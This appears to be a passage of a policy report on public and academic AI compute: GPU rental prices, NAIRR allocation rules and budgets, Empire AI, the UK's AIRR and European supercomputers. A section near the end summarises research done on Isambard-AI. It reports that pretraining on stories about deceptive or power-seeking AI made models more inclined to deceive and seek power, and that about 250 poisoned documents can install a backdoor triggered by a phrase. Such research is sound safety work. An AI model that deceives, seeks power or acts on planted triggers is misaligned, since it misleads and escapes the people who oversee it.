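The formula assumes that the chips are available throughout the run, which is rare on a shared machine. Kempner's scheduling system aims to give each lab a fair share averaged over several months, and large jobs from labs with high recent use may have to wait, according to the Kempner Institute's *Governance & Fairshare*. Ordinary jobs can run for at most two days, so a longer run has to save its progress, stop and rejoin the queue. An interruptible queue has no cap on GPUs, but its jobs lose their place whenever more urgent work arrives. A lab that wanted 96 GPUs for 90 days without a break would probably need a reservation. The run would also take up most of a typical project, since the median project in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted about four months.

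The chips in a training run have to combine their corrections after every step, so a slow network between machines leaves them idle much of the time. Kempner's H100 and H200 machines hold four GPUs each, so a run on 96 GPUs spans 24 machines, which the institute connects with a fast InfiniBand network. Many universities lack such a network. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 41 percent of respondents said their cluster could not run a job across several machines. If such a cluster has ten machines with eight GPUs each, a single run can use at most eight GPUs.

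Good utilization also takes skilled engineers. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the best combination of memory-saving settings ran 2.3 times as fast as the median one, so a group that picks its settings without testing them can easily lose half its compute. Kempner employs research engineers for this work. A Yale task force, quoted by The Harvard Crimson, put the computing share of the founding gift at $150 million over 15 years, and Sabatini said this included engineers' salaries. A former lab employee may have the skills, but at a university without such a team, doing this work would take time from their research.

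Failed runs and preliminary experiments take a larger share than any of these. Two recent papers report how much, though for small scientific models rather than language models. *IADR* (2026), on simulating moving surfaces, lists training runs that took about 284 GPU-hours on V100s, an older Nvidia chip. The whole project, including failed runs and early designs, took more than 2,900. In *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026), the final model took about 189 GPU-hours on H200s, while development took around 1,400 across 44 training runs. Those earlier runs used slower GPUs, so the ratio in FLOP is smaller than the ratio in GPU-hours.

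Final runs similarly accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. If a Kempner lab divided its 90 days of compute the same way, it would have about 3×10²² FLOP for the final run. That is enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 700 billion tokens, and a little over twice the compute used to train the largest Pythia model in Khandelwal and colleagues' benchmark. This is a more realistic estimate than GPT-3 of what a well-supported professor at one of the best-equipped universities in the world can train.

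### Renting the same chips

A researcher with money could avoid the queue by renting GPUs, at prices that depend on the seller and the contract. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions at specialist cloud companies put the H100 at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a commercial guide updated that month, lists Amazon's price as $5.97 for capacity booked and paid for in advance. 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), a Korean news report, gives September prices on the trading platform Ornn of $4.56 for the H200 and $3.28 for the H100. The two chips have the same peak computing speed, so the H100 is the better buy for any run that doesn't need the H200's extra memory.

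| What the researcher rents | H100 GPU-hours | At $2.74 | At $3.53 | At $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model | 1,300 | $3,700 | $4,700 | $8,000 |
| 16 chips for a year | 140,000 | $384,000 | $495,000 | $837,000 |
| 96 chips for 90 days | 207,000 | $568,000 | $732,000 | $1.2 million |
| A run of 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | $19 million | $25 million | $42 million |
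| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | $192 million | $248 million | $419 million |

The three training runs in the table assume 40 percent utilization and would cost twice as much at 20 percent. None of the prices includes staff, data storage or experiments. A single run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about as much as the whole cluster Harvard is considering buying, and the university would own no chips afterward. A grant could cover the smaller jobs. The table also shows what a good affiliation can be worth, since a Kempner user who kept 16 H100s busy all year would be using compute worth at least $384,000.

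Buying is cheaper than renting for a group that can keep its machines busy. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000 and the cost of reserving the equivalent from Amazon for five years at about $650,000. A machine with four H100s, which they priced at $130,000 in 2024, would cost as much as renting four H100s continuously for about 16 months at $2.74 per GPU-hour, before electricity and maintenance. Renting makes more sense for a group that needs many chips for a few weeks and few for the rest of the year.

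That kind of flexible rental has been hard to find. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that capacity without a long commitment had sold out for every type of GPU. It was still sold out for H100s in April, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which also shows that contracts of three months or more typically required a 25 percent prepayment. A company can sign such a contract expecting later revenue to cover it, but a professor usually has to win the grant first, and the price may have changed by the time the money arrives.

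## Getting compute from the US National AI Research Resource

A professor who cannot afford to rent chips can apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government program that gives researchers free access to computing, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at American universities, leads the program. NAIRR matches applicants with machines that federal agencies already support and with computing that companies donate. It has no supercomputer of its own, so what it can offer depends on other organizations' budgets.

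### What the government planned and what it built

The original plan was far more ambitious. In January 2023 a federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computing and other resources and $55 million to $65 million a year for an organization to run them. The task force intended the resources for researchers and students at universities, nonprofits and government laboratories, and for small companies with federal research funding.

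At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per H100-hour, $2.25 billion would rent enough chips for nearly 12 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The task force wanted to serve researchers across the country, but a programme of that size could have considered training one model at that scale. The sum is modest by the labs' standards, as Anthropic spent about twice as much on research and development compute in the first half of 2026 alone.

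NSF launched a pilot in January 2024, after an executive order from President Biden the previous October gave it 90 days to start one (NSF, 2024). Ten other federal agencies and 25 non-governmental partners took part at first, according to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot*. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration kept the pilot and backed a permanent version in its AI Action Plan that July. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a lasting part of NSF's infrastructure, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026).

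The NAIRR Operations Center, which NSF announced on September 1, 2026, will run the permanent version of the resource. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, on an award of $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*). The center will build a single web portal, coordinate the organizations that provide machines, train users and gradually take over the pilot's work. Its award averages $7 million a year, little more than a tenth of what the task force thought the job would cost.

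None of the "$35 million for AI research infrastructure" will pay for GPUs or other research computing. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), says that the center "will NOT be funded to acquire or operate the physical hardware" that researchers use. NSF also won't pay the center to run competitions for new machines. The award may, however, make existing computers easier to find and use.

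A second programme has a similar gap. In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which are groups of universities working with state governments, companies and charities. NSF pays for coordination, technical staff and training, but each group has to raise the money for its own computers or cloud services. NSF expects to make about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million over five years, with no more than one per state or multi-state region, according to *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026). The first proposals were due on November 4.

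The two programmes total $135 million, none of which will buy GPUs for researchers. The hubs' money for staff could still help a lot, because skilled engineers get much more out of the same chips. But a hub will have only as much hardware as its state, universities and donors are willing to pay for.

### Applying for an allocation

A grant of computing time is called an allocation. The rules here come from *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a presentation given in January 2026. The Operations Center may change them as it takes over.

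The project must involve AI, and everyone who uses the allocation must work through an eligible organization based in the United States. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists universities, nonprofits, government agencies and laboratories, and small companies with federal grants among the eligible organizations. A researcher who has left a lab therefore needs a new affiliation before applying. It need not be prestigious, because the pilot's policy is to ignore the institution's size and type. Only a few of the machines require US citizenship.

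There are four kinds of allocation:

- **Research** allocations are the main kind. They last up to 12 months and require a proposal of up to three pages.
- **Start-up** allocations last up to three months on a single machine, with a cap on the amount. They are for testing code and measuring how much compute a larger project would need, and applicants get an answer within two weeks.
- **Classroom** allocations are for university courses and shorter training.
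- **Deep partnerships** involve close work with a company that provides resources, on terms and timetables that vary by company.

At least two reviewers read each research proposal. They consider whether it fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the method is sound, whether the team is ready to start and has relevant experience, and whether the project needs the resources and has justified the amount. A committee with members from every resource provider then matches the successful proposals to machines, and may assign a different machine or a smaller amount than requested.

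Reviewers expect applicants to explain how they calculated the amount of compute they request. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives examples of good and bad requests. In a bad one, the applicants asked for 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. They cited earlier experiments that had used between 500 and 2,000, but did not explain how they got from those figures to their request. NAIRR lists 48 A100s for the system they wanted, so their project would have occupied all of them for two months.

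In a request that Michael and Middelkoop call excellent, the applicants planned 200 training runs in four groups. They cited their own measurement of about 500 A100-hours per run, noted that H100s were about twice as fast, and asked for 50,000 GPU-hours plus 25,000 hours on another type of chip. Another excellent request was for $16,000 of access to an OpenAI model, based on expected monthly use and the price per token. (The applicants' monthly cost of $1,335 should have been $1,375, so clear steps apparently matter more than the last $40.)

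A common mistake is to request a large amount of compute without evidence that the team has worked at that scale. Former lab employees may have run far larger jobs than any NAIRR machine could handle, but a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from describing those jobs in a proposal. They can use a start-up allocation to run new tests and cite those results instead.

Dahan and colleagues tell applicants for a full allocation to expect a decision within three months, then one to three weeks to get set up. The promised wait was shorter in May 2024, when applicants who met the monthly deadline were to hear by the end of that month, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, or by the end of the following month, according to the NAIRR Pilot. Three months is an upper limit, so many applicants may hear sooner. But it is most of the length of a typical project,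 and someone used to starting experiments the same day would have to plan around the wait.

Researchers who receive an allocation must share their results openly and file progress reports, and NAIRR lists each project's leader, title, abstract and allocated resources on its website. This openness is a benefit for someone who left a lab to escape secrecy, but it rules out proprietary work and lets competitors see what a group is working on before the group has results.

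A NAIRR Pilot allocation does not cover salaries. The program expects applicants to have other funding for the research itself, so a new professor also needs a grant or a university start-up package to pay students and engineers.

### How much compute NAIRR has

Voltage Park, a cloud computing company, gave the pilot one million H100-hours, according to an announcement by NSF. At 40 percent utilization, the gift comes to:

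10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 1.4×10²⁴ FLOP

One project with the whole gift could do a training run four to five times the size of GPT-3's, but only 1.4 percent the size of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. NSF intended the hours for many projects in science, engineering, health and other fields. By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. Bruch's figure is about 900 research teams and educators, probably because it includes people who used NAIRR for teaching. If 800 projects had shared the gift equally, each would have received 1,250 H100-hours, slightly less than it takes to train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model once. Renting those 1,250 hours would cost about $3,400.

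In practice NAIRR does not divide its resources equally, and many projects have no use for H100s, so the request for 50,000 GPU-hours is a better guide to what a well-prepared group might ask for. The applicants did not make clear which GPUs they meant. If they meant H100s, the hours would provide about 7×10²² FLOP and cost $137,000 to rent; A100s would provide about a third as much compute. The NAIRR Pilot says there is no fixed upper limit on requests, but 20 projects of this size would have used up Voltage Park's gift.

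The federally supported machines offer much more. Dahan and colleagues list five that together have 1,360 H100s or closely related Grace Hopper chips. The largest, Vista in Texas, has 608, and the others are in Illinois, California, Pennsylvania and Indiana. The table treats all these chips as H100s and assumes 40 percent utilization.

| Compute | H100-hours | FLOP | Share of a 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
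| Voltage Park's gift split among 800 projects | 1,250 each | 1.8×10²¹ each | 0.002% |
| The 50,000-hour request, if for H100s | 50,000 | 7×10²² | 0.07% |
| A Kempner lab's full 96 GPUs for 90 days | 207,000 | 3×10²³ | 0.3% |
| Voltage Park's whole gift | 1 million | 1.4×10²⁴ | 1.4% |
| All 1,360 federal chips for a year | 12 million | 1.7×10²⁵ | 17% |

Even with all of those chips, a researcher would need about six years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and chips spread across five states could not easily work as one machine. Researchers therefore cannot use NAIRR to build leading models.

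NAIRR is more useful for work on methods. The applicants with the excellent request planned 200 small training runs, which is enough to change one part of a method at a time and see the effect. NAIRR has too little compute to test directly whether the results would hold for a model thousands of times larger.

An equal share of the 1,360 chips would be about four per project. This assumes that the 800 projects were spread evenly over two and a half years and each lasted 12 months, so that about 320 were running at any one time. A typical academic already has that many GPUs on campus, though slower ones. The true average could be lower, because some of these machines also serve NSF researchers outside NAIRR, or higher, because NAIRR's list also includes hundreds of older GPUs. Such a share would at least double most academics' compute, but it would only supplement what a researcher from a well-equipped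 lab or with a Kempner affiliation already has.

### The bill to put NAIRR into law

NAIRR still exists because NSF and successive administrations have chosen to keep it going. The CREATE AI Act (Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence), a bill in the House of Representatives, would give it a basis in law. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, argued that as computing needs grow, advanced AI research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

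The latest version of the bill, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), would open NAIRR to US-based researchers, educators and students at universities, nonprofits, federal agencies, federally funded research centers and small businesses with federal funding. NSF and the White House science office could add other kinds of organization. These rules are close to the pilot's, so a lab researcher who moved to a university would qualify under either.

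The schedule of fees is new. NSF would have to keep a free tier but could let users buy more compute at cost, which might suit a professor with a large grant who needs more than reviewers will allocate for free.

The NAIRR bill authorizes no specific sum. The committee was not opposed to naming figures, since on the same day it approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for the government's AI standards center. Authorizing a sum for NAIRR would have given supporters a target, though it would not have guaranteed the money, because Congress decides spending separately. As written, the bill would make NAIRR harder to abolish but no larger. NSF would also have to establish it only if the agency's director judged the pilot a success. That condition seems easy to meet, since NSF already describes the pilot as a success.

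The bill has broad support. The House Science Committee says it approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026. The committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists backers including IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group.

The committee vote is the last action listed on the legislative tracker LegiScan, in *US HB2385* (2025). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. The House then recessed until after the midterm elections, according to *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

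The bill's prospects in the next Congress look reasonable. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and LegiScan lists 26 Democrats and nine Republicans among the bill's sponsors. Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a wider AI bill that would put NAIRR into law and override many state AI laws. Overriding state laws is contentious, so a dispute that has little to do with NAIRR could stall its authorization. Researchers can still apply for an allocation next spring without waiting for either bill to pass, because the Operations Center already has its award.

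### Is NAIRR good value for AI research?

NAIRR was meant to reach many people, which is its best defence against the complaint that it spreads its compute too thinly. In its first 18 months the pilot served more than 400 research teams and educators in 48 states, and a year later it had reached about 900 in all 50. In teaching, a small allocation can serve many students. In one of the sample requests, a course with 150 students needed 3,000 GPU-hours for final projects, each using at least half an A100. Even on whole A100s, that is less compute than one training run of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

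Broad access may also bring in questions that companies neglect. In *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, Klosowski (2026) argues that universities and hospitals know which questions matter in a laboratory or on a ward, and can test whether a model works outside the setting where its developers built it. Klosowski suggests that institutions lend each other computing time through NAIRR when their machines are idle, for example so another team can test a finished model. Idle time suits such tests better than long training runs.

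These are good reasons for the government to fund NAIRR, but they matter little to someone deciding whether to leave a lab. That person needs a large allocation for one project, which leaves less for everyone else. The task force's budget would have eased this conflict. With the present resources, reviewers have to choose between a few ambitious AI experiments and many modest projects, and the pilot's record suggests that they have mostly chosen the modest projects.

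Dependence on donations is a more serious weakness. A gift like Voltage Park's is a fixed number of hours, and the company has no obligation to repeat it. The cloud offerings from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, three of the largest providers of AI computing, were "on pause" in September 2025 and still paused in January 2026. The federal machines are a steadier source, and their newest chips alone could deliver about 12 times Voltage Park's gift in a year. But those chips are ageing, and neither the Operations Center nor the hubs programme has money to replace them.

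NAIRR's focus has also shifted from AI safety toward the use of AI in science. In its first call for projects, the NAIRR Pilot emphasized work on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". By May 2024, AI safety was one of a dozen focus areas, and most of the others concerned uses of AI in science, health or industry. The current list opens with AI methods that enable scientific discovery. According to Bruch, the Operations Center's deputy director described the list as aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up science with AI. A chemist using a model to find new materials fits this purpose more obviously than a computer scientist studying why models deceive people.

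Despite the shift, researchers who study or test AI models can still write proposals that fit the current list. Its first item includes AI "interpretability, security and trust", and another covers open-source tools, models and methods. Dahan and colleagues give testing existing models for capabilities and security as an example of a suitable project. The hubs look less promising for this research because NSF set them up specifically to expand AI-enabled science. Federal priorities can also change quickly. Government Executive reports that since April 2025 NSF has terminated grants on topics including deepfake detection.

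For people who test leading models, the most useful donation may be access to those models. OpenAI and Anthropic both contribute to the pilot, so a professor can apply to use their models for free instead of paying by the token. But companies that provide resources have representatives on the matching committee. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the private partners, but applicants who want a company's model cannot. A former OpenAI employee who planned to look for flaws in OpenAI's models would have to let the company see the proposal first or pay for access.

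## Getting compute from state, foreign and pooled public machines

Several European governments own AI machines far larger than NAIRR's 1,360 newest chips combined. A project with sole use of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, could in principle finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about four months. But no project gets a whole machine for that long, so the rules for sharing the machines matter as much as their size.

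| Machine | Chips | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP on the whole machine | Who can apply | Largest single allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI Beta, New York | 288 B200s (August 2026) | 11 years | Staff and students of member institutions | Varies by project, in "service units" (October 2026) |
| CalCompute, California | None (May 2026) | – | Undecided | – |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 GH200s (October 2026) | 18 months | UK-based researchers | 1.4 million GPU-hours (2026) |
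| Alps, Switzerland | about 10,750 GH200s (2025) | 9 months | Mainly Swiss institutions | about 6 million GPU-hours, for Apertus (2025) |
| JUPITER, EU | about 24,000 GH200s (2025) | 4 months | Institutions in the EU and associated countries | Varies by call |
| Each planned EU gigafactory | about 100,000 (2025 plan) | a month or less | Undecided | – |

The times assume 40 percent utilization. For training, a GH200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and a B200 is about two and a half times as fast.

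A Harvard researcher with every suitable Kempner chip would need ten years for the same run. In Europe, the obstacle to a public run of this size is therefore mainly how governments choose to divide time on their machines, but that obstacle is still large. If a project split its compute between the final run and everything else in the same proportions as OpenAI did in 2024, it would occupy JUPITER for more than three years, leaving nothing for the climate scientists and physicists who also use it.

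### New York and California

Empire AI is a $500 million consortium of New York universities and research institutes, backed by the state and private donors. Its second machine, Beta, cost $40 million and came fully online in August 2026, according to UBNow's *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026). The Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) calls it the country's most powerful academic research computer. That is doubtful for ordinary training, because the 288 B200s listed in UAlbany's *Empire AI Beta* have a combined peak of about 0.7×10¹⁸ FLOP per second, slightly less than Kempner's 808 main chips. The claim is more plausible for running trained models, because B200s are especially fast at the low-precision arithmetic that this work can use.

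More than 300 projects were waiting to use Beta when it opened. Split equally, it would give each project just under one B200, equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s. Empire AI has enforced a service-unit budget for each project since October 1, 2026, according to the University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Cluster Information*. Columbia University tells its researchers that projects over budget can use only a free, low-priority queue, where other jobs can interrupt theirs.

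A much larger system, Gamma, is coming. Empire AI once expected to complete the permanent centre in 2026. The building is now due at the end of 2027, according to UBNow, and the full system is expected to be running in the first half of 2028, according to Columbia University's *Empire AI*. A researcher who takes a job in New York now should plan the first year or two around Beta.

California has passed a law providing for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but the cluster does not exist yet. The law, SB 53, is better known for its safety rules for frontier developers. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* gives a consortium until January 1, 2027 to submit a report on how the cluster should work. But the consortium cannot form until the legislature provides money, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which was still campaigning for the funds in May 2026. The Coalition expects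 the University of California to host CalCompute if possible, so a post there might eventually bring access, though that prospect is worth nothing in a job negotiation today.

### The UK's AI Research Resource

The UK spent £250 million on the first phase of its AI Research Resource (AIRR), which opened in July 2025 with two machines: Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. In November 2026 the government published an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which judged the early phase a success and the speed of the set-up "remarkable". *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. The project count is firmer evidence than the users' answers, because people who receive free computing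 have an incentive to praise it.

London Economics found that the machines had enough capacity to meet demand in the period it studied, but warned that demand was already starting to look "constrained by system capacity". The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* says that every call for access has been oversubscribed. Both can be true because each call offers only part of the machine's time, so a new machine can have idle chips even when applicants are turned away. By mid-2026, however, Isambard-AI was regularly running at capacity. Academics now also compete for its time with Sovereign AI, a government venture fund that offers computing to start-ups.

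A companion study by the consultancy Technopolis tried to measure demand across the country, and its headline numbers are not usable. As Salmon reports them, the UK needs 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year. Even the lower figure would keep 3.8 million H100s busy day and night, more than twice OpenAI's estimated fleet. The study also puts the share of demand met by national programmes at around 15 percent, which would be at least 5 billion hours. Isambard-AI can supply:

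5,448 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 48 million GPU-hours a year

The estimate is still wrong if "billion" is a slip for "million", because national programmes would then supply only 5 or 6 million hours, about an eighth of what Isambard-AI alone can provide.

#### What one project can get

Newcomers start with the Gateway route, which offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* estimates that successful applicants will get access about a month after applying, considerably sooner than NAIRR promises for a full allocation. Renting 10,000 GPU-hours would cost about $27,000 at October's H100 transaction price.

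The largest awards are far bigger than the rest. In the UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, applicants could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours. At 40 percent utilization, the maximum award provides about 2×10²⁴ FLOP, more than six times GPT-3's training compute. It would cost $3.8 million to rent and is more than Voltage Park gave to the whole NAIRR pilot. But the call had a budget of about 8 million GPU-hours, enough for only five maximum awards.

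Each applicant to the call had to review up to five rival proposals. The organizers then sorted proposals into three tiers and used a partial lottery when there was not enough compute to meet demand. A strong proposal could therefore lose by chance, which makes the scheme risky for a research group to depend on. The call offered no money for salaries, and it favoured AI for science, in fields such as fusion and materials, although its first priority area included new algorithms.

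The conditions let the government pause a project's access to make room for "urgent national requirements", which matters especially to a researcher trying to avoid a national project. The government promises as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling, but the researcher has no right to refuse.

#### How quickly the machines age

In November 2025 Isambard-AI was 11th in the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and Dawn was 92nd. A year later they were 15th and 117th, even though the list had its fewest new systems in 33 years because AI data centres absorbed the hardware (Shilov, 2026, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*). Companies seldom enter those data centres in the TOP500, and the list ranks machines by a test of high-precision arithmetic that matters little for AI. The UK machines have therefore fallen further behind the frontier labs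 than their ranks indicate.

UKRI, the UK's research funding agency, removed Dawn from AIRR's offer on October 15, 2026, 15 months after the service opened. Its replacement, Zenith, uses newer AMD chips. The government put £36 million into the upgrade, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). HTN, a health technology news site, reports that the upgrade gave Cambridge six times the supercomputing power. Newer chips are so much better value that public machines need regular replacement, and a single large purchase stays competitive for only a few years.

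In its *UK Compute Roadmap* of July 2025, the UK government committed more than £1 billion to making AIRR 20 times larger by 2030. Progress was slow at first. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, gives the same chip counts for April 2026 as for July 2025. Bristol puts the cost of Isambard-AI at £225 million, so another 19 machines like it would cost over £4 billion. The government can meet its pledge with little more than £1 billion only if computing becomes about four times cheaper, which the Cambridge upgrade makes plausible.

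Twenty Isambard-AIs would equal about 109,000 H100s, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under a month. But OpenAI already has about 15 times as many. The UK's promised twentyfold growth over five years is about 80 percent a year, while Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year. Even if the UK keeps its promise, it could be further behind the labs in 2030 than it is now.

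### Switzerland and the European Union

Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, has about twice as many GH200s as Isambard-AI. It has also held its ranking better. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) for June ranked it tenth, and Inside IT's *Schweizer Supercomputer weiter in den Top 10* (2026) reports that it was still tenth in November. Alps is more useful for large AI projects than its size alone would suggest, because the Swiss have been willing to give one project a large share of the machine. The Apertus language model used up to 4,096 chips at once, nearly two-fifths of the total. The maximum UK award, spread over a year, would run only 160 chips continuously.

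The EU buys supercomputers jointly with national governments through the agency EuroHPC. JUPITER is the largest, and a second machine in its class, Alice Recoque, should arrive in France in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The EU has also set up centres around these machines, called "AI factories", that combine computing time with training and technical help. It had selected 19 by October 2025. They serve start-ups and small companies as well as academics, so an individual professor gets less computing time than the name suggests.

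Under a plan announced in 2025, the EU would help finance up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and private investors would pay for most of them. One such site could train a model at today's frontier scale within weeks. But the investors will want paying customers, and the plan does not guarantee academics enough computing time for a training run of that size.

### What an American would need

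The published access rules in New York and the UK set conditions on a researcher's job and location, but not citizenship. Anyone with a research post at an Empire AI member can use the New York pool. Members include Columbia, Cornell, NYU, the state and city university systems, and the University of Rochester. UAlbany opens Beta to its faculty, postdocs and students.

Using the UK's machines means moving there, because the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* requires projects to take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. The project leader's contract with an eligible organization must outlast the project. A postdoc can lead a Gateway project, but the largest academic awards, of a million hours or so, require a leader who is at least a lecturer, roughly equivalent to an American assistant professor.

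EuroHPC's research calls are generally open to institutions in the EU and in countries associated with its research programmes. The associated countries include the UK and Switzerland but not the United States. Large projects on Alps normally have a leader at a Swiss institution. An American researcher who stays in the United States would therefore need a partner in Europe to apply, and the partner would control the allocation.

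Moving abroad doesn't necessarily take a researcher away from military work, either. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) listed defence and national security among its four priority areas. A researcher with a civilian project would not have to do defence work, but would compete with it for the same chips.

### What shared machines have produced

Two studies on Isambard-AI are the best evidence that public compute can support work the labs care about. Geodesic Research, a group working with the UK's AI Security Institute, trained language models from scratch and found that models trained on stories about deceptive or dangerous AI were more inclined to deceive and seek power. Adding as little as 0.1 percent of artificial text about well-behaved AI had a strong effect in the opposite direction. OpenAI has since used Geodesic's data in its own experiments, according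 to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. This shows a frontier lab picking up outside work on pretraining within about a year, although using the data in experiments falls short of adopting the method for a released model.

The other study tested how much malicious text an attacker must plant in a model's training data to install a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents were enough, almost regardless of the model's size. Experts had expected larger models to need proportionally more. Both studies required control over pretraining, so the researchers could not have used a finished model they had downloaded. But neither study was the work of a professor alone with a compute allocation, and the second had a frontier lab, Anthropic, as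 a partner.

Bristol's account of a third project, the medical model Pleiades 2 from the company Prima Mente, is harder to accept. Bristol says the model has 100 billion parameters and 80 trillion training tokens, and that the project has access to one million GPU-hours. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, training it would take 4.8×10²⁵ FLOP, and one million GPU-hours provide about 3 percent of that. The numbers fit only if the model uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, or if the training was much smaller than described.

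#### Three open models

Researchers outside the frontier labs have also trained general-purpose language models and published their data, code and methods along with the weights. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. Ai2, a nonprofit institute in Seattle, developed Olmo. Stanford researchers lead Marin, which publishes its experiments as they happen, including the failures.

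| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Share of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3×10²⁴ | 6% |
| Marin 32B | October 2025 | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2×10²⁴ | 1% |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1×10²⁴ | 1% |

On its developers' general tests, Apertus performed about as well as Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released 14 months earlier. The two models have the same number of parameters and were trained on roughly the same amount of text, so the Swiss developers used about as much compute as Meta did for a mid-sized model. The largest Llama 3.1 model took six times as much compute. Marin came close to a Google model, and Olmo 3 to one from the Chinese company Alibaba, each seven months older.

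The lag of seven to 14 months is relative to mid-sized open-weight models, which were themselves well behind the leaders. The gap to the leading models of late 2026 is much larger. Compute alone differs by a factor of 16 to 90, and the labs have also improved their methods and expanded post-training. None of the three projects was building leading models in 2025, and none of their models is close to the frontier now.

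Projects like Olmo and Apertus are more valuable for research on how models learn. A researcher can trace what a model does back to the text it learned from, or resume training from an intermediate stage with one thing changed. Frontier labs don't give outsiders the data needed to do this with their models. For pretraining specialists, these projects are also the closest thing to their old job outside a company.

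Projects such as Apertus and Olmo 3 need far more people than a typical professor's group has. About a hundred people contributed to Apertus, and several dozen to Olmo 3. Marin has a smaller core team, with volunteers from elsewhere. Ai2 estimates that Olmo 3 took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours. That is also the maximum UK allocation, so a group that won one could in principle repeat the final run if it had the staff and a recipe that already worked, but it would have no hours left to develop a new recipe.

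Of the three projects, only Apertus relied mainly on a public machine. Ai2 trained part of its first Olmo model on LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland, but has since relied on other clusters. In August 2025 the NSF committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a five-year project led by Ai2 to build open models for science. That comes to about $30 million a year, less than a top American computing department spends. Marin trains on chips that Google provides free to researchers. All three projects publish independently of the frontier labs, but two depend on companies that sell or build frontier AI.

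### The proposal for a "CERN for AI"

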